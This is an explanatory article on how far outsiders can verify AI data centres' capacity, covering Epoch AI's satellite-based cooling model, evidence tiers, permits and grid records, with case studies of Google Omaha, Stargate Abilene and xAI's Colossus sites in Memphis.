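# How much of a data centre's AI computing capacity can outsiders verify?

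## What does it mean to verify a data centre's AI capacity?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers for training and running AI models. Companies and governments announce these sites in gigawatts of electricity or in numbers of chips. In July 2025, for example, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced Hyperion, a site with an expected capacity of one gigawatt on a plot almost the size of Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Verifying such a figure means checking it against evidence that does not come from whoever announced it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification more broadly, as one party attesting to the actions of another. It lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and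 their location among the things outsiders could verify.

Even at a single site, outsiders can verify some claims better than others. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research nonprofit Epoch AI's public directory of large AI data centres, puts the power for computers at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, at 237 megawatts (MW). Epoch estimates this mainly from satellite images, using a model that converts visible cooling equipment into megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which here means roughly 170 to 330 MW.

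Less is known about the chips. Epoch estimates that Omaha has the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, but that figure depends on an assumption about which of Google's own chips went into which building. The three buildings have the same estimated power, 79 MW each, yet Epoch counts the first as equivalent to 40,000 H100s and the third to 111,000, because it assumes the third has newer chips. The third building's opening date, 30 June 2026, is also an estimate, based on an image from mid-May that showed little construction work left. Epoch lists the user of the machines as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

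### What the buildings contain, and the units

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. The chips sit in racks, steel cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a common Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Nearby are rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

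People often confuse two measures of a data centre's power. **IT power** is the electrical power that its servers and network equipment can draw. **Facility power** also includes what cooling, power conversion and lighting draw. Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity is the **peak PUE** (power usage effectiveness). Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Companies more often publish the average PUE over a period, which tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. For the 96 sites in its directory, Epoch AI gives 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 of facility power, so even an accurate headline figure can mislead by a fair margin if it isn't labelled as IT or facility power.

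Chips differ so much that computing capacity needs a common unit. The **H100-equivalent** (H100e) is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. "8-bit" is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and to Epoch's knowledge most training runs for leading models use that format. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same H100e may perform quite differently on real work.

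Getting from megawatts to H100e takes two steps, first converting megawatts to chips and then chips to H100e. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's entry for a large campus in Texas, lists 103 MW of IT power, about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e for the first building. The round numbers here are close to these figures.

- 100 MW of IT power ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 50,000 chips
- 50,000 chips × 2.5 H100e per chip = 125,000 H100e

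With a peak PUE of 1.4, the same building needs 140 MW of facility power. The 2 kilowatts include more than the chip, which draws a little under 1.2 kilowatts by itself. Epoch multiplies the chip's draw by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the site's other IT equipment.

The weak point in estimating computing capacity from power is the chip type. Epoch's figures for Omaha work out at about 2 kilowatts per H100e in the first building and 0.7 in the third. At those ratios, 100 MW would power 50,000 H100e or 140,000 H100e. Someone who knew a site's exact power but not its chips could therefore be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

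All of these figures describe **capacity**, which is what the installed equipment could do at full load, not how much it is used. According to Epoch AI, average consumption at the sites in the directory is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### A chain of claims

The statement "This company trains its models on 50,000 chips in Texas" contains five claims, each usually harder for outsiders to check than the one before.

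1. **The site exists.** Large cooling systems have to stand in the open air, which makes big sites hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e.
2. **It can draw so much power.** Cooling units, generators, substations and permits all bear on this, though each bears on a slightly different quantity. Generators, for instance, show how much backup power the operator wanted, which may be well below the site's peak.
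3. **It holds so many chips of a given type.** The chips are indoors, and no satellite sees them. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the directory's data fields, has separate entries for the source of the chip type and the source of the chip count, and each is either "Company disclosure" or "Estimate".
4. **The chips are running.** A finished building may stand idle or half full. In images from 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then put the start of the other two at 23 May, which is itself an estimate.
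5. **A named party uses them for a named purpose.** AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Epoch names a user for 71 of its 96 sites, with a label for how sure it is. A name still leaves open whether the chips train new models or answer customers' questions.

The order has exceptions. Epoch is confident that OpenAI uses Abilene, but has had to estimate the type of some of the chips there. An error in one estimate also carries into the next. When nobody has disclosed a chip count, Epoch derives it from the IT power, so a 30% error in the power causes a 30% error in the chip count, on top of any error from mistaking the chip type.

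### Five tiers of visibility

The table sets out five **visibility tiers** that grade the evidence behind one claim about one site, because "verified" and "unverified" are too coarse for claims like these. One tier depends on a **proxy**, something observable, such as cooling fans, from which an outsider calculates a quantity that outsiders can't observe.

| Tier | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
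| Inspected | An outsider with granted access has counted or measured the thing itself | An auditor walks the halls and counts racks |
| Corroborated | At least two sources of separate origin, one of them outside the operator's control, agree on the quantity | Cooling capacity at Omaha, from satellite images and a draft air permit |
| Inferred | An outsider has calculated the quantity from a proxy | Omaha's 237 MW of IT power |
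| Asserted | The only source is the operator's or government's own statement | Oracle's statement that it has "delivered" six buildings at Abilene |
| Unseen | The capacity is known only as a remainder | Chips that a manufacturer sold and nobody has located |

A tier applies to a single claim about a site rather than to the whole site, because some claims have stronger evidence than others. At Google Omaha, for example, Epoch's estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matches the water flow in the permit, so the cooling capacity is corroborated. IT power is calculated from cooling capacity, and the chip estimate is calculated from IT power, so both are inferred. The user's identity is inferred at best.

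The tiers are a working scale for this reference, because no standard one seems to exist. There are several partial scales, which differ mainly in what they grade. Gigawatt Map, a small open-source atlas of data centres, gives each site one of four labels. Its top label, "verified", covers power figures that the operator disclosed as well as those in regulators' files. Here, an operator's figure with no other evidence would count only as asserted. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses ranked evidence tiers to decide which of the 9,946 data centres in its inventory are geared to AI. It separately ranks nine kinds of evidence for each site's power, with reported IT power or validated site power at the top. That order favours direct figures over reconstructed ones, which makes sense for estimating emissions, but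 it does less to separate figures that somebody checked from those that a company simply published. The paper's handling of gaps is worth copying, because it leaves facilities without specific public evidence of AI use unresolved instead of counting them as sites without AI.

Research on other effects of data centres comes closer to grading single claims. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) grades every reported sound level on a five-tier scale, from residents' uncalibrated readings at the bottom to peer-reviewed measurements on calibrated instruments at the top. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) ranks its sources by type, with corporate disclosures, which it treats as self-reported, below peer-reviewed research and government documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale for audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that range from an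 audit of one AI system over a few weeks to continuous verification that could catch active deception. These levels grade how closely a whole company is scrutinised, so they would not help much with a claim about how many chips are in one building.

### Independence and precision

The tiers measure how much a figure depends on claims made by the party it describes, not how accurate the figure is.

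On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings at Abilene, totalling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That total equals six times 103 MW, the power per building reported earlier by Crusoe, the company developing the campus. But both companies have a stake in the project and may have taken their figures from the same design documents, so the match is not independent confirmation.

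By contrast, Oracle and Crusoe do not control the commercial satellite images in which Epoch AI counts chillers, but the power it calculates from that count may be off by about 40%. The evidence is strongest when both kinds agree. Epoch AI has six figures for facility power at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own models, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. These figures corroborate the power of a building there, though only within a fairly wide range, while the delivery of the chips rests on Oracle's statement.

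An exact count can also mislead if it is unclear what is being counted. Nvidia's "GB200" is strictly a unit with two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" might mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch finds that industry sources usually mean the smaller number, and it cross-checks each case. An outsider who doesn't check which is meant could be off by a factor of two, which is more than the usual error of a satellite estimate.

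A capacity figure therefore needs both a tier and an error range, and improving one doesn't always improve the other. A second rough estimate from a separate source may raise the tier but leave the error range about as wide as before. An inspector who counts racks would probably improve both.

### Who needs the figures

Different people need information about different links in the chain. Grid planners care about power and how it fluctuates. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, points out that data-centre operators report their peak demand when they apply for a grid connection, but this number doesn't show how the load behaves. Training runs can raise or lower demand in under a second. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance once led 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at the same time, and the utility and grid operators had to reduce power plant output quickly. On 4 May 2026 the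 North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued its highest level of alert over such loads, and its first recommendation was to collect detailed information about them. Without that information, planners make cautious and expensive assumptions, and consumers pay part of the cost.

Investors want to know whether the capacity a company has announced exists. In Epoch's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, chips and buildings together. At that rate, the uncertainty about Omaha's power alone (170 to 330 MW) means the site could be worth anywhere from about $6 billion to over $12 billion.

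The number of fans and generators next door matters more to residents than H100e. So little of the evidence was in journals that the noise review had to search municipal records, legal filings and news archives.

Export-control officials need to know whether particular restricted chips are where the buyer declared them to be, so power matters very little to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends video inspections as a cheaper, less robust supplement to in-person visits.

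Designers of international agreements ask for the most verification. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states would have to confirm both that the declared uses of large collections of chips follow the rules and that nobody has undeclared collections. Satellite images and other open sources would only supplement stronger methods, such as security features in the chips, monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. The search for undeclared sites has no natural end, since even a thorough check of every known data centre would not rule them out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before the other parts of an agreement do, because the less computing a violation takes, the more a hidden facility resembles an ordinary building.

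## What can satellite images show about a site's capacity?

Almost all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, so the cooling equipment in a satellite image gives an idea of how much power the computers inside could draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch concentrates on cooling because it often has little direct information about a site's power. Epoch wants to know the power first so that it can work out the site's computing capacity and cost.

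Most of the images are electro-optical, meaning a sensor records reflected sunlight and the result looks like a photograph taken from above. Clouds, smoke and roofs block the view.

### What each resolution shows, and what it costs

The resolution of an image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The cooling fans at Google's data centre in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, so each would span 11 pixels in an image with a resolution of 50 centimetres.

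| Resolution | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | About half of one | Cleared land, roads, new roofs |
| 50 cm | 11 | Data halls, rows of generators, substations, the large fans on cooling towers |
| 30 cm or finer | 18 or more | The number of small fans on each chiller |

The 10-metre images come from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They are free and frequent, which makes them good for dating changes over a wide area, such as a roof replacing bare ground. They are too coarse for counting cooling fans. Epoch AI has used them to measure the land area of Colossus in Memphis, Stargate in Abilene and Meta's planned Hyperion campus. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses them to estimate how much vegetation construction removes.

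To see a site's equipment, an analyst needs commercial images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the place, the resolution and the seller. A recent high-resolution image of a site costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Google Earth shows many sites in fine detail for free, but users can't choose the date of the images. Old images are generally easier to get than new ones.

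At $1,000 an image, photographing one site every month would cost $12,000 a year, and photographing all 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory would cost over $1.1 million. In practice, coverage has gaps. Epoch has five high-resolution images of Omaha, and the latest was almost four months old when Epoch updated the site's entry on 3 September 2026.

Aircraft and drones can take more informative images than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these images show details of a few centimetres and can be taken at an angle, which resolves some of what is ambiguous from straight above. But aircraft and drones need access to the airspace, and a government with something to hide can refuse it.

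### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

A data hall is a very large building with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white to reflect the sun. Many warehouses look the same from above, so Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment beside or on top of the building.

- **Cooling units** are rectangular and have fans on top, which sometimes appear only as dark holes.
- **Backup generators** are smaller rectangles in a neat row along the side of the building. They have no fans on top, though their exhaust stacks may be visible.
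- **A substation** in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a big building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data centre.

Any one of these features could mislead on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, so a tower on a building as big as a data hall is not unusual. A substation may serve the factory next door. It may also be hard to recognise, since substations in China are often inside buildings, with only the outgoing cables visible. Desert sites in the United Arab Emirates may also have indoor substations because of the heat. The combination of all three features, in quantities that match the size of the hall, distinguishes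 a data centre.

Cooling equipment, generators and a substation don't show that a data centre is for AI, because ordinary data centres have them too. The difference is one of degree, since AI racks produce much more heat for the same floor space. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that cooling might distinguish the two, but expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. They also cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that over 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. That share will have fallen since, but an analyst who knew of a new data centre only from an image would still have reason to doubt that it was for AI.

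Analysts usually have some idea of where a data centre is before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings there that matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, Epoch also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centres from images without first knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings may look too generic.

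Once an analyst knows a site's location, a series of images gives a fairly clear record of construction: cleared ground, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and finally the cooling and electrical equipment. This evidence is much more direct than any estimate of power, because the analyst only has to see whether, for example, a building has a roof. Images from early 2025 showed that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates they contradicted the builder's account of its progress.

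### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's method of turning cooling equipment into power, the cooling model, has six steps.

1. **Identify the type of cooling.** Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water, and each has one or more fans that may be several metres wide. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils full of refrigerant, and they look like shipping containers with many small fans on top. Some chillers pass their heat to water instead. These usually stand indoors, and the towers they feed are what the satellite sees.
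2. **Count the units, and the fans on each unit.** At Abilene, for example, the chillers stand in long rows and have 24 fans each.
3. **Measure the fans and the unit.** The diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit both say something about its capacity.
4. **Estimate how much heat each unit can remove.** Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The one for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model.
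5. **Multiply by the number of units and divide by the cooling overhead.** The result is the IT power. The division is necessary because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.
6. **Multiply by the peak PUE.** The result is the facility power.

As formulas, the last two steps are:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
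- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch based its default peak PUEs, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, partly on industry averages. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, and the research firm SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical data centre that rents out space. The largest cloud companies have lower PUEs than most. Air cooling also tends to result in a higher PUE than evaporative cooling.

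Epoch's *Methodology* gives no default for the cooling overhead, but its definitions imply a range. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead has to lie between 1 and the peak PUE. Even if a site were known to have exactly 140 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4, its IT power could be anywhere from 100 MW (140 ÷ 1.4) to 140 MW (140 ÷ 1), depending on the overhead.

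### The calculation for Google Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with Google's site in Omaha. In a close-up of one building, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. From these it calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site provides a check, listing a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers convert water flow into heat using the cooling tower ton, a unit that corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and to 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) per hour, or 4,396 watts.

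- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The estimate from counting fans in a photograph differs by 0.6% from the figure in a document written for a regulator.

However, this match is between nominal capacities. The permit gives a flow of water, and how much heat the water carries away depends on how much the towers cool it. The standard conversion assumes a drop of 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). Cooling a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit releases one BTU, so at that drop a flow of 3 gallons a minute, or about 1,500 pounds an hour, releases about 15,000 BTU an hour. At Omaha, the same flow would carry away 169 MW if the towers cooled the water by 8 degrees Fahrenheit and 254 MW if they cooled it by 12. The permit therefore confirms that Epoch identified the towers correctly and judged their size well, but it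 is weaker evidence of how much heat they remove on a working day.

Epoch AI's directory entry for Omaha lists much less IT power than the cooling formula implies. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead can't exceed 1.2, so the building's 210.5 MW of cooling should mean at least 175 MW of IT power. The directory gives each of the three buildings 79 MW, or 237 MW in total. If all three had the same cooling, the formula, applied literally, would give at least 526 MW. Neither the entry nor the *Methodology* explains the gap.

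Epoch's power estimate of 237 MW is less than half of what the published formula would give. Operators commonly install more cooling than they need so that they can repair one unit while the others run, which may explain the gap. Epoch may also have assumed that the towers run well below their nominal capacity, or relied on other evidence for the power. Any of these reasons could be sensible, but the close agreement with the permit supports only the cooling figure, not the further judgement used to reach 237 MW.

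### How large the errors are

The largest error comes from the cooling equipment. How much heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its operator runs it, and Epoch AI finds from manufacturers' specifications that the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. An earlier version of the methodology, quoted by 404 Media, attributed this range to fan speed, and a still photograph doesn't show how fast a fan can turn.

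In practice, the errors Epoch has found are smaller. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In others it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. People who use the directory usually have only the model's estimate and want the true value. If the same range held for them, an estimate of 100 MW would correspond to a reference value between 85 and 130 MW.

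These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Its largest error was originally higher, and Epoch then tuned the model using theoretical considerations and the same reference data. That is a reasonable way to improve a model, but accuracy on the sites used for tuning is poor evidence of accuracy on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so the model could agree with them because both methods make the same mistake. Only two are true values, which is very few for a directory of 96 sites, and one of them, which seems to be Omaha's, depends on an assumed drop in water temperature. It would be more convincing if Epoch published an estimate for a site and later compared it, unchanged, with a figure released by the operator.

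Epoch's overall margin of error for IT power is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The margin covers only 80% of estimates, so one in five should be off by more than that. That would be about 19 sites across the directory, and nobody outside the companies knows which ones.

If an analyst miscounts the fans at one site, that doesn't affect the count at the next, so such mistakes should largely cancel out in a total over dozens of sites. A wrong assumption about fan speed or cooling overhead shifts the estimate for every site with that type of cooling in the same direction, so these errors add up.

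A count of fans gives a more reliable estimate of IT power than of facility power, because the facility estimate also depends on the peak PUE, whose two default values differ by about 17%.

### When the cooling is misread or missing

Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a far larger error in a capacity estimate than miscounting fans. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers and used the model to estimate a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. Both types of unit have fans on top, but air-cooled condensers blow air over coils, and without evaporation a fan of the same size removes much less heat.

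The error was large enough for Epoch to notice, because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same confusion had turned 150 MW into 250 MW at another building, the result might well have looked plausible and gone into the directory. Epoch says it has since refined its models, and one lesson was to identify the cooling type correctly.

Some sites use more than one type of cooling equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colossus, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which an analyst has to tell apart before counting them. Meta's Prometheus is even harder to assess because it combines weatherproof tents, leased data centres and buildings of Meta's usual design. 404 Media reports that Epoch based its estimate on land use maps and gas turbine permits as well as images of the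 cooling equipment.

Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside to count, and the cooling model doesn't cover it, so analysts can't estimate its power in the usual way. They can still find the sites and follow their construction, because the buildings are easy to recognise, as the search in Mississippi showed, and the backup generators are in plain view. According to Epoch AI, one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The gap is substantial for now, since it affects the ordinary buildings of one of the largest cloud companies, but Epoch expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

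### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power it uses.

Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful at the time. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, they thought that satellite and aerial images could detect undeclared data centres, and pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities. But finding an undeclared reactor is important in itself, whereas finding another large data centre matters only if the analyst can say something about what it holds.

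Heim and Pilz were right about chips, and nothing since has changed that. When Epoch has to assume a chip type, it relies on sales data, not the image. The Federation's report accepts this limit but suggests partly getting around it with photographs of a hall's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, which might show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. This would be worth trying, but the report gives no example of a chip estimate made this way, and a row of racks looks the same whether it is for this year's chips or those of three years ago.

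The Federation's report argues that satellite images can support broad estimates of a data centre's power capacity. Its example is Colossus, where estimates by Epoch's method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published figure was 300 MW. This is a weak test, because the range is so wide that it would also have included a published figure of 220 MW or 480 MW.

In the report's other example from Colossus, Memphis's public utility had said that one substation at the site would have a capacity of 150 MW. Another substation looked about the same size in the images, which suggested that it would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later plans for the site confirmed this. The images showed only that the two substations were similar in size, so the estimate depended on the utility's figure for the first one.

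Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) made a bolder claim, that images combined with permits and hardware specifications can give a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". For a large site with recognisable cooling, a factor of 1.4 either way is better than a reader of Heim and Pilz would have expected. But "narrow" seems generous for a range whose top is twice its bottom, and the cooling model has had few independent tests. The comparison with Heim and Pilz is also inexact, because they doubted estimates of power consumption and the model estimates capacity.

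Satellite images can still catch large discrepancies. Scher and colleagues (2025) give them roughly this role in the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as a method less precise than on-site inspections but able to reveal major differences between the infrastructure a country has declared and what it has built. The size of the errors in capacity estimates gives some idea of how large a difference must be to count as major. If a company announces 300 MW of IT power and the cooling suggests 250 MW, the image does not contradict the announcement. If the cooling suggests 100 MW, the difference is worth investigating, because the company may be describing a later phase, the analyst may have misread the cooling, or the announcement may be false.

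Images are also more useful for refuting claims of capacity than for confirming them. Chips can't run for long without cooling, so missing cooling equipment is strong evidence that a building of a familiar design is not yet at full capacity. In an image of Omaha from 21 October 2025, only two of the cooling towers at the third building had fans, and Epoch AI counted no computing capacity there. By May 2026 the building looked almost complete, and satellite images from then on would have been much the same whether its halls were full of chips or empty.

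## What do permits and power records add?

Before a company builds a data centre in the United States, it usually has to tell several public bodies what it plans to install. Generators pollute the air, cooling uses water, and a large new load can strain the grid, so each requires separate paperwork. Many of these files are public, and their figures are close to the ones an analyst needs to measure AI capacity, though the public bodies don't collect them for that purpose.

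| Record | Who files it | Who checks it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | The operator, often through a subsidiary | State or county air regulator | Number, model and size of generators and turbines |
| Building permit | The developer | City or county | Address, floor plans, number of buildings |
| Water permit | The operator | State or local water agency | Volume of water |
| Tax-abatement agreement | The developer and a local government | The local government | Promised investment |
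| Utility statement | The utility | The utility's engineers, sometimes a public board | Megawatts requested, approved or supplied |
| Notice of new load | Utilities, to the grid operator | The grid operator | Megawatts expected, and when |

Air permit applications often cover more than the generators. Epoch AI has found blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name in them. But the name may be unfamiliar. The permits for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, are in the name of CTC Property LLC, and a power plant that xAI runs across the border in Mississippi belongs to MZX Tech LLC, so someone who searched only for "xAI" could miss both.

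The operator supplies most of the numbers in a permit, so a permit application without other evidence counts only as asserted. The numbers still deserve more trust than a press release, because an agency engineer reviews them and the operator risks a penalty if it builds something else. A utility's statement is stronger evidence than a permit application, since the utility is a separate organisation that has to deliver the power.

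Investment and water figures are harder to convert into megawatts. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a promise to invest $3.8 billion suggests a site of 100 MW. But only $12 billion of that $38 billion is for construction and land, so if the promised sum excludes the computers, it suggests more than 300 MW.

Evaporating a million gallons of water a day removes a little over 100 MW of heat, so water use could in principle show how much cooling a site does. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) describes a planned wastewater recycling plant in Memphis, named after Colossus. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, expected the plant to produce 13 million gallons a day. Evaporating all of that would remove about 1,400 MW of heat, several times the power that xAI had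 requested for the site. The capacity is so high because the plant would also supply a power station, a steelworks and others, which makes it a poor guide to the size of Colossus.

### How generators bound a site's power

Operators often buy enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak load. Suppose an air permit lists 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 150 MW in total. If they can power the whole site, facility power is at most 150 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power is then at most 107 MW.

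If the same generators carry only half the load, the site's facility power is 300 MW, but the list of generators is the same. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. One likely reason is that a training run can stop and resume later from a saved copy, so the operator may protect only the cooling, the network and the stored data. At such sites, backup capacity is closer to a minimum for facility power than a maximum, and even that minimum can be too high if the operator has bought generators early for a later building.

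The total supply gives a firmer limit. Apart from short bursts from batteries, a site can't draw more than its grid connection and its own power plant can deliver together:

- Peak facility power ≤ grid supply + on-site generation

This is true whatever the backup covers, but an analyst needs both figures. The limit may also be far above the real load, because one source may be there to replace the other.

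### Colossus in Memphis

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026, built the first Colossus in a former Electrolux factory. In July 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the city's utility marked two substations on a satellite image of the site, an existing one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. The second was the Federation's basis for putting a third, similar-looking substation at about 150 MW as well.

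In a public update in May 2025, the utility, MLGW (2025), reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW. The Federation's figure matched this request, but the substation that would provide the extra power was still under construction, and the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, had not yet approved the extra load. Adding up the capacities of the three substations that May would have given 308 MW, about twice what the grid was delivering.

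xAI did not wait for the grid. It began installing gas turbines in June 2024, and in spring 2025 an aircraft hired for the purpose photographed 35 of them. Their combined capacity was over 420 MW, according to a legal appeal quoted in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous digest of documents about the dispute.

None of xAI's 35 turbines had a permit in spring 2025, so there was no permitted number to exceed. MLGW described xAI's application as still pending on 5 May, and the Tri-State Defender reported that the Shelby County Health Department issued the permit on 2 July. That permit covered 15 permanent turbines, according to other local coverage. The Federation writes instead that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would make the 35 a clear breach of a limit.

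The main dispute was over whether the turbines needed a permit. According to the digest, the department treated temporary turbines as "nonroad engines", which are exempt from local permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected that view in January 2026. Turbines without permits don't appear in permit files, so for about a year the best public evidence of how many were at the site came from photographs.

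The civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) and a local group appealed against the permit in July 2025. The digest reports that the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot on 15 December, after xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. By then the Federation had counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October, fewer than the 15 the permit allowed. On 7 April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that CTC Property wanted to reduce the permitted number to 12. The operator's later filing matches the satellite count, so together they corroborate the number of permitted turbines.

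The turbines' capacity still doesn't show how much power the site uses. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over xAI's second Memphis site, lists the same turbine model at 13 MW. At that rating, 12 turbines provide 156 MW, about half of the 300 MW that xAI had requested from the grid. In spring 2025 the turbines could provide over 420 MW while the grid supplied 150 MW, but the site wasn't necessarily using 570 MW.

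It isn't clear what the permitted turbines are for. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, called them a "secondary emergency backup power source". But according to a legal notice published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, permitted turbines and the TVA were both powering the site by the end of summer 2025. Both descriptions may be right, because xAI has agreed to use less grid power when demand is high and could run the turbines then.

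### The second site

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its gas plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state let portable turbines run there for up to a year without air permits, so again there was no permit showing the number of turbines.

The turbine count became public through the NAACP's lawsuit, whose April 2026 complaint cites emails in which xAI's consultant told the state regulator which turbines were arriving. In September 2025 the consultant described a plan for 18 turbines with a combined output of 400.5 MW, and an aerial photograph from 31 October showed 18. In December the consultant announced nine more, and images from January to April 2026 showed at least 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW. The emails and images agree at both stages, which is good evidence of the number of turbines but weaker evidence of the power in use, since a thermal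 image from 31 October showed only nine of the 18 clearly running.

The turbine count also casts doubt on a claim by Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX. According to the digest, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster when it started up. The TVA did not announce the site's grid connection until about the start of December 2026. Without another large, undocumented source of power, 495 MW of turbines could not have run a gigawatt of equipment early that year.

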